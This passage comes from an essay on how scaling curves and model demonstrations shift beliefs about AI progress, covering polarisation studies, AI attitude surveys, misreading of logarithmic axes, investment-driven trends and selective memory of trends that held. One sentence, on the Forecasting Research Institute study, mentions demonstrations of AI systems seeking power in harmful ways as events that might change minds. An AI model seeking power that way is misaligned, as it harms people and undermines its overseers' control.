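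Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online and got the same pattern, with larger shifts. They still think the original conclusion is wrong, because every student read both studies, leaving no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents alike moved in the direction of the evidence. They also report that no replication has found polarisation when researchers measured attitudes before and after instead of asking people how much their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarisation was "a real but infrequent outcome".

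The finding that has held up is that people rate evidence as better when it agrees with them. Nostalgebraist and the GPT-3 team disagreed about what the same SuperGLUE plot showed. People can also read curves differently, as when Kaplan et al. and Thompson et al. drew opposite lessons from similar lines. But a number fixed in advance leaves less room for argument about whether the result was good.

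If Guess and Coppock are right, GPT-3 should have moved enthusiasts and sceptics the same way, but it could still have left them looking further apart. If one person gives human-level AI within some period a 1 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent, evidence that multiplies both their odds by five moves them to about 5 and 83 percent. The gap between them grows from 49 points to about 79, even though they responded identically to the evidence.

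### What experiments on beliefs about AI have tested

No published experiment appears to have compared how trends and demonstrations affect beliefs about AI progress. Researchers have tested something like each separately. According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and found that those who read about the rapid development of generative AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had people in a sample of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI directly. These participants felt no more at risk from it and liked it better.

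The two studies measured different things in different countries, and neither showed its participants a scaling curve, so they don't establish that both kinds of evidence have little effect. Among other work, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk, mixes the two kinds of evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines familiarity with safety concepts instead.

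For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a small 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, and had them rank future events by how much each would change their minds. The sceptics tended to rank the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways highest. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong candidate for changing minds in either group. The study asked about the danger of AI rather than the pace of progress, and people can be wrong about what would persuade them. Still, the result fits the invented doubter above, who learns little from another point on a curve.

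*Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) used a design that would suit the missing experiment. It compared people who saw a whole series at once with people who experienced its events one at a time, which resembles the difference between reading a scaling graph and meeting each new model as it comes out. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a randomized trial on beliefs about technological progress, may come closer to the subject, but the public registry withholds its design, and the trial was due to run until 30 September 2026.

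### Axes and curve shapes

The choice of axis can bias a reader in either direction. In a study by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, half the students saw an epidemic plotted on a linear axis and half saw it on a logarithmic one.

| Question | Correct on ordinary axes | Correct on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases were there on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| When did cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
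| Which country's path will this one follow? | 60% | 96% |

The logarithmic axis helped people see where the curves were going but made them much worse at reading what the curves showed. About half of the people who saw it thought that steps that looked equal represented equal increases. When asked to predict the number of cases, people with ordinary axes guessed too low and people with the logarithmic axis guessed too high.

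The grid lines on a scaling graph's logarithmic horizontal axis are evenly spaced, but each step to the next one costs ten times as much as the last. Someone who reads the graph quickly can see the direction of the trend correctly without realizing how expensive it is to continue.

The choice of curve matters just as much when there are few data points. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the METR task-length data that forecasters usually fit with an exponential. METR had found that an S-curve put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future, but in this paper's fit it had already passed. The paper presents this as a sign that the exponential forecast is fragile, not as a forecast of its own. METR's later measurements don't look like a slowdown, but those of the longest tasks are too unreliable to rule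 one out.

### Trends that depend on the spending they inspire

A trend can continue because people believe in it. In 2020 Branwen described OpenAI's plan as a "virtuous cycle", in which scale produces powerful abilities, the abilities attract funding, and the funding pays for more scale. Amodei's forecast of $1 billion and $10 billion models assumed that something like this cycle would continue.

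Belief in scaling can affect how soon people buy compute, but not how far loss falls for a given amount of it. Any trend plotted over time, such as the growth in compute or METR's task lengths, therefore partly reflects how much investors have been willing to pay. If they refused to fund the next tenfold increase in compute, progress over time would slow even though every scaling law still held.

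Disbelief in scaling can also be self-fulfilling. A few months after GPT-3, Branwen challenged his readers to name one new model of the ordinary, dense kind with at least 17 billion parameters, the size of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. A sceptic who looked only at release dates would have seen a plateau, but it existed partly because sceptics who controlled budgets had not funded larger models.

The loss curve did not help Branwen forecast how organisations would respond to GPT-3. He thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophy because of the model, but within two years several had.

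*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay from 2026, argues that the trends could still break but that betting on a break is no longer the conservative position. One reader replied that the growth in AI companies' revenue would also be consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrow products that never lead to general intelligence. That objection is fair about revenue. It doesn't apply to the fall in loss as compute increases, because enthusiasm for AI can't lower a model's loss, but loss is also less directly related to what customers buy.

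### Remembering the curves that held

People tell the story of GPT-3 because the curve held. Few write about a trend that bent where everyone expected it to. As another invented example, suppose that half of all promising trends hold, and that people remember 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the ones that break. Three quarters of the trends they remember will have held, so they will trust the next one more than they should. The thousands of ordinary series on which damped forecasts did better help correct this bias, because nobody chose them for having kept going.

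People can also be selective about which of a forecaster's predictions they remember. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says Hans Moravec's old projections of computing power held up, because they put the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. Yudkowsky's essay against biological forecasts cites Moravec's failed date for strong AI as a warning. The two writers probably had different predictions in mind, and each remembered the one that suited his argument.

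OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. This trend was as clean as any in the field, but it broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it, and people who argue for trusting smooth trends rarely mention it.

Trusting a slow trend can mislead just as badly. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions, the best language models went from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, this slow improvement led many people to expect that real progress would take years more. The ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's model on the same test.
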